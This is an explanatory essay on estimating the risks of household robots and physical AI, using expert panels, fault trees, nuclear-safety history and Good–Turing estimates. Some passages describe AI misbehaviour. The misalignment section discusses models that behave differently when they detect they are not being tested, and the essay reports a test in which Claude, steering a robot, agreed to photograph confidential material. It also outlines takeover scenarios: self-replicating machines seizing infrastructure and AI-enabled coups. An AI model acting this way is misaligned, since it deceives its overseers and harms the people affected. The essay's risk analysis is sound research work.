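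Experts and the superforecaster Dan Mayland forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips robotaxis would provide in 2027 and 2030, given an estimate of 0.27% for late 2024. The experts' median was 7.3% for 2027 (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*) and 20% for 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Mayland answered 2.2% and 17.3%. He assumed that the share would double every year, while the experts' figure for 2027 requires it to triple every year. Mayland thought the experts had given too little weight to regulation and manufacturing. Stating the growth rates makes the disagreement easier to check than arguing about whether robotaxis are "taking off".

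Some LEAP forecasts of AI's abilities already look too cautious. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the evaluator METR reported a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

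Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In a survey about 2025, forecasters were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Self-driving executives, however, overestimated progress in their field. Home robots depend both on fast-moving software and on slower things such as hardware, factories and permits, so it isn't obvious whether forecasts about them should be adjusted up or down.

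Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe involving AI had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be only weak evidence that 0.3% was a better forecast than 3%.

Wording can also distort the results. One LEAP question asked forecasters to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as if they were direct probabilities. Comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected this after readers objected. A predicted share of the panel can differ greatly from a probability. For example, if everyone is sure that 30% of the panel will describe progress as rapid, the chance that a majority will do so is close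 to zero.

SaferAI, a research organisation, uses expert elicitation to turn test results into estimates of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates must rely heavily on experts because AI has few precedents, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses elicitation for power plants. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), SaferAI's method combines Delphi panels, experts simulated by AI models, and a computer simulation that repeatedly samples from the experts' ranges. A panel on cyberattacks can start from decades of incident data, but one on biological weapons has to reason about attacks that haven't happened. A panel on home robots could use incident data to estimate the risk of bruises, but would have to assess the risk of a hijacked fleet without past cases.

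There is little evidence yet that such panels estimate AI risks accurately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, questions whether elicitation works for such new and technical questions, and notes that few experts understand both AI development and the area where the harm would occur. A panel assessing robots would face the same shortage, because it needs people who know both robot foundation models and how old people fall.

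### Forecasting questions about robots

Few public forecasts concern robots, and hardly any seem to estimate how often robots will hurt people. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks will cost under $20,000 by 2030. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* covers changes in employment in manual jobs, and LEAP has had a round on robotics. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) stands by his forecast that no robot will help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028, because he has seen no reliable demonstration of even one. These forecasts can help estimate exposure, but not injuries per hour.

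A company could write its own seed questions from the records described in earlier sections. Experts could answer the following questions in December 2026, and the results should be available within a year.

| Seed question | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| How many humanoid shipments will IDC count worldwide in the first half of 2027? | Nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026 |
| How many driverless rides will Waymo complete in California in September 2027? | 1,528,823 in September 2026 |
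| How many injury crashes in total will Waymo's safety hub imply for driving up to June 2027? | 183 up to June 2026 |
| How many robot accidents from the first half of 2027 will OSHA's severe injury reports show by 1 December? | About ten a year in 2015–2022 |
| What share of MAUDE's new surgical robot reports in the first half of 2027 will describe an injury or death? | 14% in 2000–2013 |
| How often will Google's newest general-purpose model in October 2027 cause harm in Chang and colleagues' robot-arm scenes? | 24% for Gemini 4 Argon |

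The company would have to run the last test itself. It should also add questions, because six are too few and Waymo's rides and crashes both depend on the size of its fleet.

Each question has to name the source that will be used to settle it. Bank of America forecast 90,000 humanoid shipments for 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By IDC's count, makers would have to ship more than 65,000 in the second half of the year to reach that number. Fewer than 50,000 would be enough by the count of the Chinese federation, which had already counted more than 40,000 in the first half.

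### Breaking up a vague question

A question like "Will home robots be dangerous in 2028?" is too vague to answer or score. Mayland first checks the definitions, then checks whether the baseline figure measures the same thing as the question. The LEAP baseline, for example, covered only Waymo, but the forecast covers every company. He then looks for a trend, imagines that his forecast has failed, and asks what caused the failure.

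A forecast can depend more on the detailed terms of a question than on its subject. When LEAP asked whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027, Mayland answered 2%, mainly because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication. Similarly, a forecast of "reported injuries" could depend on how long a regulator takes to publish its reports.

The company might replace its vague question with four that experts can answer separately. The figures below are invented.

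- How many of its robots will be working in homes in 2028? (20,000)
- How many hours will each one work that year? (500)
- During what share of those hours will someone be within reach? (30%)
- How many injuries needing hospital treatment will the robots cause per million such hours? (3)

Multiplying these answers gives nine injuries. If two experts first estimated totals of 2 and 50, they can now see whether they disagree about sales, use or safety. The company can also check the first three answers long before it has enough injuries to check the last.

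Breaking up the question doesn't remove the uncertainty. Suppose the 90% range for each of the four figures runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total runs from 1 to 81 injuries. The range is wider if the errors tend to be in the same direction, as they might be if an expert who overestimates sales also overestimates how much owners will use the robots.

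### Can panels judge rare events?

Experts forecast better when they learn how their past forecasts turned out, but they get little feedback on events that almost never happen. Standard scores don't help much either. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a fatal accident has a 1% chance of happening this month, a forecaster who says 0.1% will score worse, on average, than one who says 1%, but only by 0.00008. Saying 60% instead of 50% for a coin toss worsens the average score by over 100 times as much. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still underestimate the risk of deadly accidents tenfold.

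Seed questions show whether an expert is generally overconfident, but an expert who is good at forecasting robot sales may still be poor at forecasting deaths. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Seed questions about injuries and test failures are therefore better than questions about sales, although injuries and test failures are still much more common than deaths.

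A larger panel may not solve this, because its members may have read the same company announcements. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 20 experts' estimates reduces the error only about as much as averaging two independent ones. The company would gain more by adding a hospital nurse and an insurance investigator than by adding ten more roboticists.

The people who know a robot best often work for its maker, so they have a commercial interest in how its risks are judged. Excluding them would lose information, and Todd's results suggest that insiders aren't always far too optimistic. It is better to ask them for facts, such as how often the robot's grip slips, and to publish their forecasts separately from those of independent experts. Seed questions will expose some bias, but an employee can answer a seed question about Waymo's rides accurately and still play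 down the dangers of their employer's product.

Panels also answer only the questions they are asked. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that just 16% had named the event that went on to move markets. Similarly, even a perfect forecast of robotaxi crashes per million miles would have given no warning of what happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

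### What AI forecasters add

AI models can now do some of this work. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters on Metaculus still beat the best bots by 20 points per question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026) reported that the gap had almost closed by spring 2026. On questions from that summer, the two were statistically tied. AI agents probably also match skilled people on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticised earlier claims for leaving out important qualifications, and recommends combining superforecasters with AI. The firm sells superforecasters' services, but its advice is reasonable for questions where neither superforecasters nor AI have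 a track record.

AI models' clearest advantage is the number of questions they can answer. A panel of busy specialists might answer 20 questions once, while AI models can answer hundreds every week and give reasons for each answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has several leading models search the web and submit weekly probabilities for catastrophic risks, including estimates of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. A robot company could collect similar forecasts after each software update and ask its human experts to look into any large change.

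The company can also score AI models on seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of models and found the weights most useful when a group included unreliable models. The seed questions should be about future events, because a model may have seen the answers to questions about past events in its training data or online.

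AI forecasters have no more data on rare robot accidents than people do, and their errors may be more alike than people's because developers train them on much of the same text. If ten models all put the risk at one in a million, they could be repeating one mistaken estimate, so the company should check which sources each model relied on before treating their agreement as evidence.

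## How can one estimate the risk of harms that have never happened?

When a harm has never happened but the steps leading to it have, an assessor can estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. For example, no household humanoid seems to have scalded anyone yet, but robots drop things, people walk through kitchens while someone is cooking, and doctors know what boiling water does to skin. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Hellman proposes using this method even for nuclear war, partly because looking for the steps can uncover paths to disaster that nobody had noticed.

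### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If two failures must both occur, the assessor multiplies their probabilities. If either one is enough and both are rare, adding their probabilities is accurate enough.

A hypothetical robot that carries pans of hot liquid could spill one in two ways. Its hand might slip (one trip in 500) and its grip sensor might fail to correct the slip (one slip in 20). Or someone might bump its arm (one trip in 1,000) and the robot might fail to steady the pan (one bump in ten). Each would happen on one trip in 10,000, so the robot would spill a pan on about one trip in 5,000.

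An event tree works forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences, branching wherever events could go more than one way. The table shows the branch from a spill to a serious burn, using invented figures.

| Step | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with hot liquid per robot each year | 100 | 50 to 200 |
| Chance of a spill on one trip | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 |
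| Someone is within reach | 25% | 12.5% to 50% |
| The liquid hits them | 40% | 20% to 80% |
| The burn is serious | 25% | 12.5% to 50% |

Multiplying the estimates gives

100 × 0.0002 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.0005

serious burns per robot each year, or five a year for a fleet of 10,000. If the errors in the five figures are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the fleet runs from about 0.3 to 74 burns a year.

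Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the chance of a spill, which is also the easiest step to test. The robot can carry cold water in the test so that no one gets burnt. In 50,000 trips it should spill about ten times, which is enough to estimate the spill rate to within a factor of about two. The range for burns would then shrink to about 1 to 24 a year.

The tree also needs other branches. If nobody is within reach, the spill still leaves a wet floor, and someone may slip on it an hour later. An assessor who forgets a branch, such as the robot handing a hot pan to a child who asks for it, in effect assigns it a probability of zero.

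Multiplying also assumes that the sensor is no more likely to fail during a slip than at other times. If steam causes one slip in ten and blinds the sensor each time, the sensor will miss about 15% of slips instead of 5%.

### One fault in 10,000 robots

Shared causes matter even more across a fleet. Two hypothetical fleets each have 10,000 robots and cause an average of five serious burns a year. In the first, the robots fail independently. In the second, the only danger is a faulty software update, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cause 500 burns before the company could stop it.

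The first fleet would have between one and 11 burns in almost every year. The second would have none in 99 years out of 100, so it would have a 90% chance of going ten years without any. The second company would therefore learn almost nothing about its main risk from ten years without a burn, while one year without a burn in the first fleet would be strong evidence that the estimate of five was too high. An insurer able to pay 20 claims a year could easily cover the first fleet, but a bad year in the second could bankrupt it.

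The average is the same, so reporting only the expected number of injuries hides this difference. The size of the worst event depends on how many robots run the same software, how quickly the fault causes harm and how long the company takes to notice and reverse it. A fault that causes problems only in a heat wave could go unnoticed until every robot has it.

### How estimates for nuclear reactors turned out

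American regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. The country's water-cooled power reactors had run without a meltdown for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By the rule of three, this record could show only that meltdowns happened less than once in about 67 reactor-years.

Earlier attempts to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident had produced very different answers. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes one estimate from the 1960s of no more than one major accident in 500 reactor-years. Another ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion.

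The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) combined event trees with fault trees. It used data on failures of parts, such as pumps and valves, and on mistakes by operators and maintenance workers. Sixty people worked on it, and it took three years. They estimated that a reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years of operation. They acknowledged that they couldn't prove they had included every possible accident, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the total much.

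A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. But it concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because nobody could quantify failures with a shared cause. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought the study's director, Norman Rasmussen, agreed. In January 1979 the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission said it did not regard the study's overall estimate as reliable. The commission still supported wider use of the method, and told its staff that they could use the study's figures to compare designs but not as the main basis for a decision.

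Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a small loss of coolant, which the operators made worse. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study had found that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk than those breaks did. Wellock says the accident restored the study's reputation.

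The study's estimate of the meltdown rate has held up less well than its list of weak points. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight meltdowns at commercial reactors worldwide in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one in 1,900, which is ten times the study's rate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts more narrowly and finds three to five, which implies a rate between one in 2,000 and one in 5,000. There seem to have been no meltdowns since 2012. If the 417 reactors that the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, listed in July 2026 are typical of the years since then, Raju's rate would now be about one in 2,600.

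The study covered only American water-cooled reactors, so this comparison isn't entirely fair. Three of Raju's eight meltdowns, including Chernobyl, happened in other types of reactor, and only one of the eight, Three Mile Island, happened in the United States. At the study's rate, 100 reactors running for 45 years, which is roughly the American experience, would have had about a 20% chance of at least one meltdown. The American record is therefore consistent with the estimate, but applying the estimate to the whole world would have greatly understated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry reply to Lewis, had argued that the estimate was probably 12 times too high.

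Manufacturers later published much lower figures. Westinghouse estimated that its AP1000 reactor would have a meltdown about once in 2 million years. If every reactor up to 2012 had been that safe, the expected number of meltdowns would have been 0.008. Newer designs may well be safer, but for this estimate to be right, the AP1000 would have to be about a thousand times safer than the industry's overall record.

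Assuming that failures are independent is an easy way to reach such small numbers. According to Raju, in 1966 General Electric put the risk of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year, reasoning that three subsystems would each fail once in 100 years. In 2011 a tsunami simultaneously disabled 12 of the 13 back-up diesel generators at the Fukushima reactors in Japan. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about one in 100 billion.

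Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) say in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that statistical studies have almost always found the industry's tree-based estimates far too low. Specialists reply that the method isn't at fault, because many assessments deliberately leave out outside events such as floods. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help someone who mistakes the published figure for the total risk.

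Wheatley and colleagues also found that nuclear accidents became less frequent and typically less costly after Three Mile Island, while the largest ones became more extreme. Fukushima caused nearly 60% of the total damage from 174 accidents since 1946. An analyst who had averaged the damage from earlier accidents would have badly underestimated the cost of the next large one. A robot company could also underestimate the damage from a large accident if minor injuries from its robots fell every year while more of the robots came to depend on one model.

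For robots, the trees are therefore more useful for finding the weakest step than for estimating the total risk. They also need regular revision. Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, describes its risk assessment as a continuing process.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and a sound argument A. The full probability is

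P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". In their example, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction would raise the estimate of one serious burn per 2,000 robots by only 0.1%, so the correction matters mainly for very small probabilities.

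A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that the top ones do. The flaw may be in the theory, in the model of the particular case, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the test yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

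Physicists calculated that an American particle collider had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of setting off a reaction that would destroy the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a gap in the reasoning. The argument relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. For a later collider, a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify such confidence.

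The hardest part of the formula to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is for the colliders. A flawed safety argument doesn't mean the danger is real: when the two researchers corrected the gap, their new upper limit, one in a trillion, was lower than the old one. Anyone can get an alarming total by choosing a high value for this term. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how little reassurance a tiny number provides than for measuring the risk.

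Critics have also objected that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, because there is no plausible mechanism in either case. A fleet-wide robot failure does have a plausible mechanism, so a robot company couldn't use this answer to dismiss the risk.

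A second, independent safety argument can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But two teams that use the same simulator or list of hazards may make the same mistake, as programmers do when they write separate versions of the same software.

### Hazards that nobody has met yet

Like simulators, trees contain only hazards that somebody has thought of. A company can still estimate how often its robots will meet a new one, using a formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Say the company has logged 1,000 near misses and sorted them by type, and 40 of the types have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next near miss will be of a new type is

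number of types seen once / number of near misses = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

We can see why by removing one near miss from the log and checking whether its type appears among the other 999. For 40 of the 1,000 near misses it doesn't, so each of those would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the rest.

The estimate has limited precision. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Suresh, 2017) shows that in the worst case, its average squared error is about 0.6 divided by the number of observations. With 1,000 near misses, the typical error in that case is about 2.5 percentage points. Even with a million, it could be nearly 0.1 points, so the formula can't show that the chance of a new hazard is below one in a million.

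New hazards can keep appearing for a very long time if there are many of them and each is rare. Two robots might each meet a hazard once in 1,000 hours on average, but the first faces ten hazards that each occur once in 10,000 hours, while the second faces 10,000 hazards that each occur once in 10 million hours. After a million hours of use, the first robot's maker will almost certainly have seen all ten hazards and can fix them. The second robot's maker will have seen only about 950, and fixing them all would only reduce the rate of hazards from one in 1,000 hours to about one in 1,100.

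The Good–Turing formula can distinguish these cases. In the first company's log, each hazard appears about 100 times. In the second company's log, about 900 of the 1,000 entries are hazards that appear only once.

In *Surprise Metrics*, the safety engineer Koopman (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises arrive before deciding whether to deploy a self-driving car. A surprise here is a gap in what the designers knew about the world, not an ordinary software bug. If surprises arrive every hour during testing, they will probably do so in early use as well. Koopman expects the rate will never reach zero. He adds that a low rate is reassuring only if the company is actively looking for surprises, which includes investigating odd behaviour that did no harm.

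Some evidence suggests that the formula works on real events. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky reported testing it on more than 50,000 terrorist incidents in some 12,000 cities. Predictions for cities with few or no incidents in one year matched the next year's numbers well. But the formula assumes that past and future events come from the same source, so the company has to recalculate after each major update. The result also depends on how the company sorts its log. Counting "toy on the stairs" and "shoe on the stairs" as separate types produces more surprises than counting both as "object on the stairs". The formula also doesn't predict how severe the harm from the next new hazard will be.

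### Five scenarios without a first case

The largest harms people fear from physical AI are even harder to estimate, because some of the steps that would lead to them have never happened either. Alt's talk on "physical AGI" set out five scenarios. Separating the observed steps from the inferred ones shows where evidence could change an assessor's mind.

Alt calls the first scenario asymmetric autonomous violence, in which a small group uses autonomous machines to do harm that once required many people. Armed drones and autonomous weapons already exist, but the claim that small groups could obtain and operate them on a large scale is an inference. Evidence that attackers had begun to rely on autonomy would support the scenario. Evidence that they kept steering by hand when autonomous systems were easy to get would count against it.

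The second is AI-assisted development of biological weapons. Automated laboratories already carry out experiments, but nobody has shown that AI and robots could replace experienced scientists' practical skill at every step of making a working weapon. Researchers can study part of this safely by testing whether beginners with AI and laboratory robots can complete harmless procedures that beginners without them can't. A large difference between the groups would be a warning, but finding no difference would be reassuring only about the systems tested.

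In the third scenario, machines build copies of themselves and take over infrastructure. Robots already do some of the work in factories that make robots. Most of the scenario is inferred, because the machines would also have to get materials, chips, electricity and repairs without human help, and keep going while people tried to stop them. A factory that does 99% of its own work still depends on people. An assessor could track how long whole supply chains run without people and what makes them stop.

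The fourth such harm is an AI-enabled coup. Alt and colleagues argue that a coup needs soldiers willing to support it, and that automating an army could cut the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few. The first claim has some historical support, since soldiers have refused orders in past coup attempts. No one knows whether armies will automate that far, or whether a small faction could then control the machines. The risk would grow if fewer people had to approve an order to a robot force, and shrink if several independent bodies could each block an order.

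The fifth, embodied emotional manipulation, is the easiest to test. People already become attached to chatbots. In this scenario, a physical body strengthens that attachment and someone uses it against the person's interests. Researchers could give volunteers the same software in a robot or on a screen and compare how much each changes what they buy or whom they trust. If the body made no difference, this would be mainly a problem with chatbots.

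### Why attacks and misalignment have no steady rate

Attacks are harder to predict from past rates than mechanical failures are, because attackers respond to what defenders do. A motor fails at a fairly steady rate because it wears out in much the same way each time. Replacing a faulty part that causes 80% of a robot's failures will remove about 80% of them, but fixing a weakness used in 80% of attacks may only send the attackers to another. Attacks may also become more common as a fleet grows, because control of 10,000 robots is worth more than control of ten, so years without an attack on a small fleet are poor evidence about a large one.

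Orlitsky acknowledged that the Good–Turing approach fails in some cases involving competition. He also argued that nobody can calculate the probability of a single event such as a nuclear war next year. Hellman is more hopeful that event trees could help, but when he debated that probability with the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, they agreed only that it was too high.

Misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, also has no steady rate. If thousands of robots run the same model, a harmful tendency is probably present in all of them or in none, and the next version of the model may differ. The tendency may also appear only when a robot has an opportunity it never had before, or when the model detects that it isn't being tested. A million hours without an incident could therefore include very few situations that would trigger it.

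An assessor can still estimate parts of the chain. If 20 skilled testers try to take control of a robot and all fail, then by the exact formula, similar attempts could still succeed up to 14% of the time. This figure is useful for comparing two designs. To turn it into a yearly risk, the assessor must also judge, perhaps with an expert panel, how many people will try and how skilled they will be. It is more honest to make the result conditional on that guess, as in "if ten capable groups try", than to hide the guess inside a single probability.

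### Speculation and the cost of waiting

Critics can reasonably call much of this speculation. Anyone can invent a scenario, assign it a 1% chance and multiply by a billion lives. Inventing ten more makes the total look worse without adding any evidence. Focusing on such scenarios could also draw attention away from people whom robots are already crushing during maintenance. Researchers in the field admit that their evidence is uneven. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, for example, describes its section on groups of interacting AI systems as the most speculative and least supported.

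*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. A government that ignores a scenario until it first happens acts as if the probability were low enough to ignore, which is also a guess. The essay compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch even though they had no large statistical trials to support them.

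The comparison supports some warnings more than others. The *Challenger* engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, so they were extending an observed pattern. A warning about laboratory robots could rest on similar evidence if tests showed beginners completing harder procedures each year. There is much less evidence for a warning about self-replicating machines, because most of the steps are still inferred. The reply shows that a lack of cases doesn't justify assuming the risk is zero, but it doesn't show how high the risk is.

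Waiting for a first case is also more dangerous in some scenarios than in others. The first cases of emotional manipulation by robots would probably affect a few people at a time, so researchers who were watching could learn from them before the harm spread. But a successful coup could put its leaders in charge of the courts, the press and the regulators, leaving nobody free to investigate it.

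## In what order should evidence be gathered?

A company that wants to sell a household robot could test the robot's grip on a bench, simulate millions of chores, hire people to attack its software, or lend it to volunteers. The company can't afford every study at once, and some of them put people at risk. To choose an order, it first has to work out which results would change what it does next.

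### Which study is worth paying for?

The value of information is how much better, on average, a decision turns out if the decision-maker learns something first. Suppose the company has to choose between launching its robot now and redesigning the hand. It thinks there is an 85% chance that the robot is good, in which case a launch brings a net benefit of $20 million. Otherwise the robot is poor, and injuries and a recall lead to a net loss of $80 million. If redesigning counts as zero, launching is worth an average of

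0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 80 = $5 million

so without further evidence the company should launch. It should redesign only if the chance of a poor robot rises above 20%.

The company is considering a home trial and a simulation. The trial would raise an alarm for 80% of poor robots and 10% of good ones. The simulation models contact badly, so it would raise an alarm for 40% of poor robots and 30% of good ones.

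| | Home trial | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Chance of an alarm | 20.5% | 31.5% |
| Chance that the robot is poor, after an alarm | 59% | 19% |
| Best decision after an alarm | Redesign | Launch |
| Value of the information | $7.9 million | Nothing |

The simulation is more likely than the trial to raise an alarm, but the company should launch whatever the result, so the simulation has no value for this decision. It might still be worth running to find faults to fix. With the trial, there is a 76.5% chance that the robot is good and passes, and a 3% chance that it is poor and passes. Launching only after a pass is therefore worth 0.765 × $20 million − 0.03 × $80 million, or $12.9 million, which is $7.9 million more than launching without the trial.

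The result depends on whose losses are counted. If injured people and their insurers would bear $50 million of the $80 million loss, the trial is worth only $1.9 million to the company. A company that counted only its own losses would skip the trial, even though the trial is worth far more than it costs when everyone's losses are counted.

Cheap tests that could stop the project should usually come first. If a $200,000 bench test has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that forces a redesign, running it before the home trial saves an average of $300,000 in trial costs, and the bench test can't hurt anyone.

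### What the research programmes of 2026 would find out

Researchers can ask what they would do differently after seeing a result, even though nobody can put credible dollar figures on coups or self-replicating machines. For example, the hardware tests Alt proposed could show which of his five threats need attention first. According to Safe AI Germany, most AI takeover scenarios require the AI to act in the physical world at some point, and researchers lack a solid account of how to detect that early.

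Convergent Robotics plans to run such tests. Its researchers would try to make leading robot models misbehave in scenarios drawn from threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm and by what steps. Alt and colleagues want to use real robots from the start because they expect the best models to learn very soon that a simulated room means a test, so one of their first questions is how to build a realistic test environment. They also plan to work directly with robot makers so that any fixes reach products.

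Alt and colleagues say they would be less convinced that physical AI needs its own methods for making models safe if strong physical skills turned out to emerge from training on text alone. They would still want better ways to monitor robots and step in quickly.

Convergent Robotics has so far helped organise a workshop on safe physical AI at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in Bremen in August 2026. The programme included risk estimation, stress testing and monitoring untrusted models (IJCAI, 2026). No results from the company's own hardware tests seem to be public yet.

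The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new non-profit, wants to train researchers instead of running a laboratory. Its founders think that too few people know both robotics and AI safety, and that many who do can't get access to robots. They plan 12-week fellowships that provide mentors, a stipend and hardware, as well as two workshops a year and an online course in 2027. They will judge the Institute by how many people start working on the subject because of it, so any evidence about risk will come indirectly and probably later.

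The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* rests partly on the claim that safety training for chatbots doesn't carry over reliably to robots. In one test that the institute's founders cite, Claude, while steering a robot, agreed to photograph confidential material for a user. Evidence that the training usually carries over would weaken their case. Signs that ordinary AI will soon be able to do robotics research by itself would also weaken it, because the founders expect capable robots to arrive first.

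Haon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026*, announced the Institute's first workshop for 12 November in Austin. In August the fellowship was still collecting expressions of interest. No account of the workshop's conclusions seems to be public.

*Open questions in physical AI safety* lists conditions that are easier to test. If safety results from a simulator reliably held for real hardware, evaluation would become an ordinary benchmarking problem. If safety trained into the model withstood attacks and unfamiliar conditions in the field, a separate system to check a robot's actions would matter less.

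Comparing simulators with hardware looks like the best place to start. A laboratory could run the same few hundred scenes on both. If the verdicts matched, researchers could run thousands of later tests cheaply in simulation. If they didn't, researchers would know to spend their money on hardware tests.

### Letting a small fleet support a larger one

Some evidence can come only from real use. Developers often start with a few machines and add more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how much confidence this practice can justify. They call it confidence bootstrapping, because a little initial confidence permits a little operation, and if that operation is safe, it can justify more confidence and so more operation.

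Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference, but it estimates the chance of getting through the next period without an accident instead of the accident rate. In the simplest version, the assessor states a prior probability that the machine has no dangerous design faults, then assumes the least favourable accident rate for a machine that does have them. That rate is intermediate, because a very dangerous machine would probably have had an accident already, and a nearly safe one probably won't have one soon.

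Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a machine has no dangerous faults, and it has worked for 1,000 hours without an accident. The company wants to run it for another 5,000. The worst faulty machine has about a 69% chance of getting through the first 1,000 hours and an 84% chance of an accident in the next 5,000. The chance of an accident is therefore at most

(0.1 × 0.69 × 0.84) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 6%

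Only the ratio between future and past use matters, so the same figure applies to 5 million hours of use after 1 million. The table, based on Bishop and colleagues' results, gives the prior confidence an assessor needs for different expansions.

| Next period, compared with all past use | Prior needed for 90% confidence of no accident | Prior needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as long | 86% | 93% |
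| 5 times | 84% | 92% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% |
| One-fifth as long | 26% | 50% |

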